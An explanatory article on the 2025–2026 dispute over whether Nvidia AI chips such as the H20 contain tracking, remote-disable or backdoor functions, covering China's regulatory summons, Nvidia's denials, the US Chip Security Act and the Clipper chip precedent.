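# Suspected tracking and remote-disable functions in AI chips, and whether military buyers can trust them

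## Tracking, remote disabling and backdoors in AI chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. The best known are the data-centre chips of the American company Nvidia, and the US government limits which countries may buy the most powerful of them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoor" risks in one model, the H20, and cited proposals in the US Congress to track exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. This began a longer dispute over whether AI chips contain, or should contain, functions that let someone other than the owner locate or disable them, and whether armed forces can rely on chips that may have such functions.

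### The chip and the server around it

Most AI accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. A computer's central processor works through a few streams of varied instructions very quickly, while a GPU performs thousands of simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of an AI model's computation. A server for AI work often holds eight GPUs, each with its own fast memory, alongside one or two central processors and the network connections. A large data centre links thousands of these servers.

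Instructions can reach the chip by several routes. Usually they come from the owner or from a customer who rents the machine. (Companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators are called neoclouds.) The user's program runs on the server's central processor and sends its calculations to the driver, software in the operating system that turns the program's requests into commands for the chip. Nvidia writes the driver for its own chips, but the owner installs it and chooses when to update it.

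A second route is through the management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board. It has its own network connection and stays on while the rest of the server is off, so a technician in another building can read temperatures, restart the server, cut its power or load new low-level software. The controller usually comes from the company that built the server. Anyone who gains control of it can stop the AI chips by turning off the server.

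Firmware is the low-level software beneath the driver that starts and runs the chip. It prepares the memory and controls clock speed and power before the driver can communicate with the chip. The owner has less control over the firmware than over the driver. The maker signs each version of the firmware with a secret number, the signing key, and the chip carries a matching public number that can be used to check a signature but not to forge one. Firmware that fails the check does not load. This protects the owner against a saboteur with altered firmware, but it also prevents the owner from writing a replacement for the maker's firmware. Anyone else who obtained the key could produce firmware that the chip would accept.

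Operators of large fleets of chips also install software that collects telemetry, the data a device sends about its own state, to learn which chips are overheating or failing. Nvidia offers one such service, called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says that the customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server, and that the agent streams data about the chips' condition to a cloud service Nvidia runs but cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. On the two newest generations of chip, the service also checks attestations, which are signed statements from a chip that prove its identity and which firmware it is running.

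### Five functions that public debate mixes

People use the terms "backdoor" and "kill switch" for several things that differ widely in who knows about them, who controls them and how they affect the owner.

| Function | Who knows of it | Who controls it | What it does to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | The owner, where the maker or the law discloses it | Whoever runs the checking service, though the owner can unplug the machine | Gives away roughly where the chip is; the chip keeps working |
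| Geofencing | Normally the owner, as a condition of sale | Whoever sets the approved area | Stops or slows the chip outside that area |
| Remote disable (kill switch) | The owner may or may not know | Someone other than the owner | Takes away the use of the chip at another party's decision |
| Hidden backdoor | Whoever planted it, but not the owner | Whoever planted it, and anyone else who finds it | Anything from leaked data to a dead chip |
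| Ordinary security flaw | At first nobody, then whoever finds it | Whoever can exploit it, until a repair arrives | Possibly the same harm as a backdoor, by accident |

Location reporting is one form of location verification, which covers any method of checking that a chip is at the location given in its export papers. The simplest method is to send an inspector. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning is a poor substitute because the signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The most discussed method relies on timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, called a ping, the chip returns a signed proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a short delay shows that the chip cannot be far away. The check gives a maximum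 distance, not an exact location, and does not need access to the data that the chip is processing.

Geofencing makes a chip's performance depend on its location. A geofenced chip would run at full speed in one country and slowly or not at all in another, much as some rental scooters lose power when a rider leaves the operator's zone. The rule could be in the chip's firmware when it is sold, so nobody would have to send a command to trigger the shutdown, but the chip would need a trustworthy way to establish where it was.

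A person or an organisation decides when to trigger a remote disable. Nvidia's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* describes kill switches as built-in controls that can disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. This section uses "kill switch" more broadly, for any function that lets someone other than the owner stop or slow the chip, whether or not the owner knows about it. Remotely wiping a lost phone falls outside both definitions, because the phone's owner gives the order.

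A backdoor is a way into a device that is hidden from the owner and that the maker or another party can use. A location reporter or kill switch is therefore also a backdoor if the owner doesn't know about it. In everyday usage, a backdoor doesn't have to be secret. In its post, Nvidia counts the Clipper Chip as a backdoor. The US National Security Agency promoted this encryption chip in 1993, and the government openly announced that it would hold keys to the chip's messages.

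An ordinary security flaw is a mistake. The standard examples are Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in central processors that let one program read another's data. Researchers found them, and manufacturers and software companies issued fixes. A flaw in firmware or a management controller might give an intruder as much power over a chip as a planted backdoor would. The two differ in intent and in the maker's readiness to fix the problem once someone reports it.

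Public discussion in both China and the United States has conflated backdoors with tracking and remote disabling. Tang's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025) reported that the Chinese regulator mentioned backdoor risks in the same statement as mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling chips. In the United States, a report carried in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said lawmakers were pressing Nvidia for backdoors. However, the bill it described, the Chip Security Act, called for tracking technology and, according to the report, left room for kill switches later. The bill's text now distinguishes tracking from kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by the bill's supporters, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the Act requires a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill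 switch or geofencing mechanism".

### Why the United States restricts AI chips

Advanced AI models need very large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has used that position to slow China down, by requiring a licence to export the most capable chips there. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the controls are meant to prevent adversaries from developing and deploying advanced AI. Members of Congress tend to be more specific. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said in July 2025 that American chips must not be used to train models that would power China's military and censor its people.

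The American limits apply to a chip's technical performance, so a maker can design a product that falls just under them. Nvidia did this with the H20, which it developed for Chinese customers. The H20 has much less computing speed than the H100, the leading chip of the same generation, but keeps the fast memory that helps in running trained models. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more. A group of Democratic senators objected that even this weaker chip gave China capabilities that its own chips could not. The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 about two weeks after the July decision.

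The US has since changed which chips can be sold to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, as of early December 2026, Washington still considers sales of the stronger H200 to China case by case, and Congress is close to barring sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

Officials call it diversion when a chip exported from the United States is moved to a country or user for which its export was not permitted. Export licences do not prevent this. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. The same article cites a Financial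 Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. CSET says that diversion indisputably occurs but that its volume is unknown.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. By 3 December 2026, however, he had told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

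The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, has few staff to trace chips through several countries and a chain of resellers, which has led to calls for location checks. If a chip could periodically prove that it was still near its approved address, investigators would learn which shipments to look into. A House committee report on the use of advanced chips by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, added to the pressure for these checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

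A Chinese company can also rent time on chips that never leave a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. A location check would not detect this, because the chips are in their declared location. The Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, these rules mainly require a licence to export advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion: Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

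### The dispute from May 2025 to December 2026

- May 2025: Members of both houses of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.
- July 2025: The Trump administration lets H20 sales to China resume, and its AI Action Plan calls for exploring location verification.
- 31 July 2025: The Cyberspace Administration of China summons Nvidia over the H20.
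- August 2025: Nvidia's chief security officer publishes the company's denial that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches.
- December 2025: Nvidia announces optional monitoring software for data centres, the later Fleet Intelligence.
- March 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes the Chip Security Act.
- July 2026: Beijing denounces the addition of the Act and two other chip measures to the annual US defence bill, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).
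- 30 November 2026: Nvidia announces that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence.
- 3 December 2026: The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backs the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026); Congress has yet to vote on the final package.

Chinese regulators say that Nvidia already has the technology to track and disable its chips, and that this puts Chinese users' data and networks at risk. Nvidia says that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and that no government should require them. American supporters of location checks want to know which country a chip is in, and say that this does not require the ability to disable it. Military planners have to ask whether, during a war, a foreign company or government could disable the chips their forces depend on.

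## China's case: American chips may be tracked or shut down

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), gave its reasons for summoning Nvidia on 31 July 2025 in a four-sentence statement. Much of the later argument depends on exactly what that statement alleged. The newsletter Geopolitechs published an English translation the same day in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

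### The statement, clause by clause

The CAC began by announcing that serious security problems in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light. It did not describe the problems or say who had found them. The German translation used in heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* is just as blunt. The state news agency Xinhua was milder in English. Its *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions only allegations of serious risks and does not use the word "backdoor".

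The CAC next wrote, correctly, that US lawmakers had called for advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" functions when exported. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) cited the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May.

The CAC's most serious claim, in the third sentence, was that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It named no experts or publications. A mature technology is ready for use, but a company can have one without building it into a particular product. The CAC did not say that the H20 contained either function.

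Some retellings went further than the CAC had. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the CAC had asserted that the H20 had a backdoor because of built-in tracking and shutdown technologies. An opinion article, ThePrint's *China doesn't trust Nvidia chips*, added GPS tracking and unauthorised data access to the suspicions, though the CAC had mentioned neither.

The regulator's last sentence encouraged this reading. It required Nvidia to explain the security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 chips sold to China, and to submit supporting materials. The wording presupposes that the backdoors exist. Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had none.

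The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as its legal basis. Geopolitechs quotes an article from each that lets officials summon a company once they discover a significant risk. By invoking them, the CAC implied that it had discovered such a risk, but the articles do not require it to publish its findings. The data-security article fits a chip supplier best because it covers any "relevant organizations or individuals". The cybersecurity article concerns network operators, and the personal-information article concerns companies that process personal data.

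Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty, and Nvidia could have been fined at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) afterward, a trivial amount for the company. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and private companies that were not required to do so became wary of buying them. Nvidia faced no review in July 2025, but Geopolitechs thought one was likely if Washington kept pushing location checks and Nvidia failed to convince the regulator.

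### Where the word "mature" came from

The closest public match for the CAC's unnamed experts appears in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), published nearly three months earlier. Its main source was Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who had designed computer chips. Foster told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The day after the summons, the Chinese business outlet Yicai cited the Reuters report as background in Qian's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (2025).

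The CAC's claim about tracking had a real American source, though a more modest one than its wording suggests. The experts were discussing the ping timing method, which Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters would show roughly which country a chip was in. Nobody had put the method into broad use. Google tracked chips in its own data centres, according to two people who knew its operations.

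The claim about remote shutdown has much weaker support. Foster wanted rules to prevent a chip from starting up if its owner had no valid export licence. This is close to remote shutdown, because whoever controlled the licences would control the chip. But Reuters described it as technically harder than checking location, and Foster was only beginning to ask manufacturers how they would do it. If this was the CAC's source, the regulator presented Foster's goal as a technology that Nvidia had already perfected.

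The other American documents in the Chinese coverage were also proposals. Congress had not passed Cotton's bill. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in a summary of the House version that the Commerce Department would also assess "second-level security mechanisms" against misuse or diversion, which left open what might follow location checks. In its AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, the Trump administration told officials to explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. A Chinese reader could reasonably take "existing" as an admission that some chips could already report their location. The passage does not mention shutting chips down. A Reuters Breakingviews column in The Daily Star, *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*, attributed the summons to the plan.

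On 21 July, shortly before the plan came out, China's Ministry of State Security gave a broader warning on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and devices and use special signals to control them remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems.

### The commentaries of August 2025

News organisations around the world attributed a 1 August commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper. The writer demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*, and compared defending cybersecurity to defending national territory.

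The newspaper never printed the piece. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, a research group, traced it to the paper's commentary account on WeChat. The author, Meng Fanzhe, signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy" and also appeared in a video version. The printed commentary pages carry the leadership's settled views, and the most authoritative articles bear a formal byline that Meng did not use. Bandurski reads the post as a way to pressure Nvidia without committing the leadership to a verdict.

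Other state outlets were more careful about the facts. *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025), published in *China Daily*, quoted experts who said that the risks would deal a huge blow to Nvidia's global business "if validated". Two days later, the newspaper's editorial *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025) said Nvidia needed to prove that both its chips and its intentions were clean.

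The harshest attack came on 10 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. It called the H20 unsafe, technologically backward and bad for the environment, and concluded that Chinese consumers could choose not to buy it, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025). According to Tech Edition's *Nvidia's H20 chip faces growing distrust in China* (2025), the account warned that outsiders might control the chip through its hardware or software. It cited as precedents a 1992 American surveillance initiative (apparently the encryption programme that produced the Clipper Chip) and the US bill from May. Neither is evidence about the H20, because the Clipper Chip was a different kind of device from decades earlier and the bill was still a proposal.

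### Why a buyer might worry without proof

A Chinese buyer has good reasons for caution even if nobody has found a backdoor. Officials and legislators in Washington wanted exported chips to report their location, and at least one congressman wanted unlicensed chips to be blocked from starting. The bills and the White House plan were public, so the buyer does not have to guess at these intentions.

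Nvidia has to obey American law, even against its own wishes. ThePrint summarises a common Chinese view that nobody in China can trust a chip that must follow US rules. The article cites the CHIPS and Science Act, but that act mainly pays companies to make chips in the United States. The export rules are a better example, because Nvidia obeyed the April halt to H20 sales against its own commercial interest. One Chinese commentator compared the return of the H20 to buying a lock from a seller who keeps the master key.

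Buyers also can't see inside the chips. Guo Tao, an AI expert quoted in Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges* (2025), argued that Nvidia's closed designs prevent outside oversight and that a company's promises cannot satisfy a national security review. In an article described by Asia Times, the technology columnist Wang Xinxi wrote that Nvidia might already have added location tracking, and that its chips have private areas of encrypted data where a backdoor would be technically possible. Chips need encrypted storage for their secret keys, so having it isn't suspicious in itself, but it leaves owners unable to rule out a backdoor. Another Chinese writer, drawing on remarks by Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, noted that someone could also plant malicious code during manufacturing, packaging or testing.

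American officials had reasoned in much the same way about Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips. They treated its products as dangerous largely because Beijing could compel the company to cooperate, and they did so without first publishing proof of a backdoor. Chinese commentators noticed the parallel and accused the United States of selling the kind of hardware it had banned.

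This argument supports caution, but it applies equally to any complex chip from a rival country, so it is not evidence about the H20 in particular. Its legal premise was also about future requirements, since in July 2025 no American law required chips to have a location function or a remote disable function.

But the law can change while a chip is still in use. The CAIS Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for location checks, argues that makers could add them through a software update, because recent chips can already send attestations. The group means to reassure people that the checks need no new hardware, but a buyer in Beijing could conclude that a chip sold without a tracking function might gain one later. The owner could refuse the update, but would then also miss fixes for ordinary security flaws.

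### Trackers hidden in shipments

Three days after Yuyuan Tantian's attack, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Two people with direct knowledge said that agents used trackers only on selected shipments under investigation that they saw as at high risk of diversion to China. The full report, published by Maritime Professional as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), also cited five people in the server supply chain who knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips.

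The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, agents or their helpers put large trackers on the boxes of a shipment of Dell servers, and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Smugglers knew about the trackers. Two China-based resellers said they routinely searched diverted servers for them, and in an American criminal case filed that month, investigators quoted a message telling one of the accused to look carefully for a tracker.

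A tracker of this kind is a separate device with its own power supply and radio. It follows one shipment and is useful only until someone finds and discards it. It does not read the chip's data or stop the chip from working. A location function in the chip's firmware would come with every unit of that model and remain for years. The owner could disconnect the chip from the network but could not remove the function from its signed firmware. An investigator can plant a tracker without Nvidia's help, while adding a firmware function requires Nvidia's cooperation or its signing key.

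The report therefore does not confirm the CAC's allegation, and it gives one reason to doubt it. If Nvidia's chips were already reporting their location to American officials, investigators would have had less need to hide trackers in cardboard boxes. Fist had told Reuters in May that the Bureau of Industry and Security had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. The government may have had a secret way to locate chips and used the trackers to protect it, or to gather evidence it could show in court, but nothing in the report suggests this.

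Chinese buyers could still be worried, because American agents had been willing to open shipments of commercial servers and put devices inside. One source said the agents sometimes tell the company and sometimes do not, and Dell said it knew of no such government initiative. Even a truthful denial from Nvidia would not cover what someone else did to a server on its way to the customer. However, the known cases involved suspected smuggling, whereas Nvidia sold H20s to China under licence.

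### Did Beijing have other motives?

Sceptics saw the summons as a move in a trade negotiation. It came soon after the July decision on the H20 and days after US-China talks in Stockholm, as Chen (2025) noted in *For Nvidia*. Two days before the summons, Reuters had reported that Nvidia was ordering 300,000 more H20s. Washington had presented the chip's return as part of a deal in which China would resume rare earth exports. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the chip, and a security scare made the American concession look even less valuable. Chen Kai, a Chinese writer quoted by Asia Times, said the Trump administration had expected gratitude and rare earths and had not foreseen a probe.

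Others pointed to Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, so that Chinese companies would keep relying on American technology. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had said that the sales would deprive Huawei of a giant market share at home. *China Daily* quoted both in its editorial on the summons. In a note that has since disappeared, the Chinese chip research firm ICwise said that the CAC's action was also a reminder to domestic companies not to depend too much on one chip. Wounded pride may also have played a part. A *Financial Times* headline of 21 August 2025, listed by the Hoover Institution, linked China's turn against the chip to "insulting" remarks by Lutnick.

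According to an opinion article in The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, Beijing had never before raised a security concern about Nvidia's products. This is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because the American proposals for location checks were only weeks or months old. A sincerely worried regulator would have had little reason to raise this particular concern much sooner.

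Beijing had plenty of reasons to make the accusation whether or not it was true, but those reasons don't show that it was false. Governments often pursue real security concerns when doing so also helps their industry or their negotiators. Trade policy alone also doesn't explain China's response, which was strongest where a hidden control would do the most harm. By mid-August, officials were discouraging purchases of the H20 most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

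The motives affect how much weight the accusation deserves by itself. If the CAC might well have summoned Nvidia even without having found anything, an outsider can learn very little about the chip from the summons and has to judge the accusation on technical evidence.

### No published technical finding

As of December 2026, no Chinese authority appears to have published a technical finding of a tracking function, a remote-disable function or a backdoor in the H20. The closest is an analysis by Chinese cybersecurity experts, published in August 2025 by an outlet tied to the CAC. MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025) describes it as a warning about potential risks, including surveillance, data theft and interference with AI development. The experts called for stronger reviews to detect backdoors and firmware flaws in imported chips, which suggests they were describing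 possible problems to look for.

A finding that others could check would include the chip and firmware version, the signal that triggers the function, and evidence of the result, such as a message sent to an address the owner had not approved or a chip that stopped on command. Security researchers routinely publish this kind of detail about ordinary flaws, and China has many laboratories able to do the work and many H20s to examine.

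Their silence is some evidence against an easily found backdoor, but a security service that found one might keep it secret to watch who used it or to exploit it. A well-hidden function might also escape a competent search. In public, the CAC asked Nvidia to supply the proof instead. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, said that the company's denial lacked technical evidence and that trust would require audits, code reviews or third-party checks.

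## Nvidia's case: no hidden controls exist and none should be required

Nvidia claims that its chips contain no backdoor that gives anyone remote access or control, and that no government should require such a control. The first claim is factual, while the second is a policy claim that depends on whether a required control would do more harm than good. Whether anyone finds a backdoor in the H20 would not settle the policy claim.

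### What Nvidia has denied

The company's denials grew broader between July and December 2025. On the day of the summons, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them", as Tang reported. "Anyone" includes the US government and criminal hackers as well as Nvidia. But the July statement didn't rule out tracking, which the Chinese regulator had also raised, because a chip that only reports its position doesn't give anyone access or control.

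The August post "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." extended Nvidia's denial to kill switches and spyware. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote it, and the company published it in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In December 2025, while announcing its fleet-monitoring software, Nvidia said its GPUs also had no "hardware tracking technology". It also told Reuters that no feature in its GPUs allows Nvidia or "a remote actor" to disable them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

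Together, these statements answer the regulator's suspicions about the chip itself, but they are a seller's assurances. None came with test results or design documents that an outsider could check.

### Reber's arguments

Reber named no bill in his post, which answered "pundits and policymakers" who wanted hardware kill switches. Congressman Bill Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, reported by Reuters, came close to a kill switch. The Chip Security Act did not go that far, but it would have directed officials to assess whether chips also needed a function that slowed or disabled them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* took a calmer view of the draft, noting that it avoided mandatory kill switches and postponed the more invasive measures until after a feasibility study.

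Reber first argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure. Security engineers prefer "defense in depth", which means layering safeguards so that no single weakness can bring down a system. A universal disable command would create such a weakness, because anyone who stole the means of sending it could stop every chip that obeys it. Reber lists MRI scanners and air-traffic radar systems among the uses of Nvidia's GPUs. The argument is sound, though Nvidia already holds a similar secret, its firmware signing key. A thief who used the key would still have to get malicious firmware onto each machine, whereas a remote disable function would already include a way to reach the chips.

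He also calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". If a law required one, every intelligence service would know that it existed and was worth looking for. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the same argument about location checks. Makers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the check might learn the location of chips used by the American government and military. That leak would be serious, but the chips would keep working, so the argument is stronger against kill switches than against location checks.

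Reber also objects that a hardwired kill switch would be a "permanent flaw". A manufacturer cannot rewire a chip it has already sold. Companies had to work around the Spectre and Meltdown design flaws, which Reber cites, with software and firmware updates. But a manufacturer can put a control in firmware instead, then repair or remove it with a signed update. The objection does not apply to a location check that runs entirely in software.

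Finally, Reber rejects the comparison with phones that their owners can find or wipe remotely, saying that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The bill's supporters have adopted this sentence for their own case, and say on their campaign page, *The Chip Security Act*, that location software would be transparent and under the owner's control. Their argument is only partly convincing. An owner who must run a location check as a condition of buying the chip knows about the software but has not freely chosen it. The owner also has little control over the software if switching it off breaks the terms of sale.

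### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that connected between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls so well that the police could not listen in. The government feared that criminals would use it. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a different system, and that the government persuaded AT&T to switch by agreeing to buy many of the new devices, at more than $1,000 each. The White House announced the programme on 16 April 1993 and called it voluntary, according to a report by the computing society ACM (1994). Manufacturers had a strong reason to join, because they could export products containing Clipper freely but needed a licence to export other strong encryption.

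The system relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key that unlocks a message. It worked as follows:

1. Two devices agreed on a new 80-bit key for each call, the session key, and used it to encrypt the conversation with a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack.
2. Each chip sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block held the chip's 32-bit serial number, a copy of the session key that the chip had encrypted with its own permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors and tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips.
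3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call until it had a block that passed its checks.
4. Police who had tapped the line opened the block with the family key and read the serial number. Two escrow agencies each held one part of that chip's permanent key. With both parts, the police could recover the session key and then the conversation.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined how the chips forced users to send a genuine block. The NSA gave him a card containing a related chip and allowed him to publish what he found. The receiving chip didn't have the sender's permanent key, so it could not verify that the encrypted session key was real. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a user could try made-up blocks until one passed. The two users would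 then have a strongly encrypted connection, and the block would contain nothing the police could use.

NIST, the federal standards agency, replied for the government in June 1994 with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It quoted Blaze's draft to show that the trick did not let an attacker read anyone's messages. It also cited his estimate that finding a passing block would take 28 minutes, far too long to wait for a phone call to connect.

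The flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's access without making their conversations less safe from outsiders. NIST was right about this, but Reber's account is misleading, because he writes that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. His claim that the scheme created centralised vulnerabilities is better supported. Blaze considers the growing database of users' keys a basic problem with the design because it would have been so attractive to eavesdroppers, though he does not report that anyone broke into it.

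In Blaze's view, Clipper would probably have failed even without the flaw, because it required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. Critics also asked why anyone should trust a secret NSA cipher, and why criminals would use a system that the government had announced it could unlock. Only AT&T brought out a full product. Officials tried to revive the idea as "key recovery", then gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules.

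### Does Clipper tell us anything about location checks?

The bill's supporters reject the comparison. On their campaign page, they say that Clipper needed new hardware, gave the government access to private communications and used secret algorithms. They say none of this is true of location checks, which chip companies would run themselves. The difference in access matters most, because someone who stole Clipper's escrowed keys could have listened to calls, while stolen records from a location service would show roughly where the chips were.

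The bill does not forbid kill switches, although its supporters say it does. Its clause on kill switches means only that the Act itself does not require one, so a later law could still require one and a manufacturer could still add one.

Clipper is a better guide to how customers react when a government uses export rules to promote a technology they distrust. Clipper was officially voluntary, though, whereas the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export.

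Blaze's discovery also suggests a different worry from Reber's, which is that a badly designed location check might be useless. Clipper's designers had to enforce a control against the person holding the device, and a patient user could defeat it in half an hour. Location checks face the same problem, since a smuggler holding the chip has a strong motive to fake its position.

### The industry associations' objections

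On 3 March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He said members were committed to obeying export controls, but that rushing to legislate complex, costly and unproven features could undermine trust in American chips around the world.

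Trade groups also raise practical objections. They say that nobody has proved the technology at a global scale, and that a controlled demonstration shows little about how well it would work against determined smugglers. Many data centres are air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), so a chip inside could not answer a ping. The groups would prefer NIST to test the methods before Congress requires any of them.

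"Untested" is the best supported of the SIA's three adjectives. The bill's supporters point to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips, but these have not faced years of attempts to cheat them. The supporters complain, with some justification, that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence against the idea. A trial on a limited number of exported chips would provide some of the missing evidence.

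The "potentially infeasible" claim is harder to defend. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the supporters quote Nvidia as saying location software is "technically feasible to develop", and that Foster says company representatives told him privately they could meet the bill's requirements. The bill also lets an air-gapped site comply through on-site audits or inventories, so not every chip would have to respond to a signal.

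In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, warns that a mandate would give the impression of growing US government control over American AI technology. Chinese companies could then advertise their own products as "tracking-free". Flynn calls allies' present worries about American technology unfounded. He concedes that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but he objects to the government requiring it and to how that would look abroad. He would rather give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money and staff.

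Other companies expect the opposite. In June 2026 six of them wrote to congressional leaders that the checks would bring more sales and faster export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Both sides are predicting how foreign buyers will behave, and Flynn's prediction is more plausible if Congress requires more than location checks. He noted that the version of the bill before the House committee in March 2026 raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip was being used for. Requiring this would be much closer to Clipper than requiring location checks alone.

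### Nvidia's interests and the limits of its denial

Nvidia had money at stake when it issued its denials. According to Tom's Hardware, the company had said its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher without the halt in H20 sales. It needed Beijing to believe the chip was safe, and it wanted Washington not to require a function that would make the chip harder to sell. The bill's supporters quote David Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". In December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits for years by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

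According to Mollman, Huang told the same hearing that Nvidia has followed the export rules. Reber also argues in his post that kill switches would damage American economic and security interests, which would mean that Nvidia's interests coincide with the country's.

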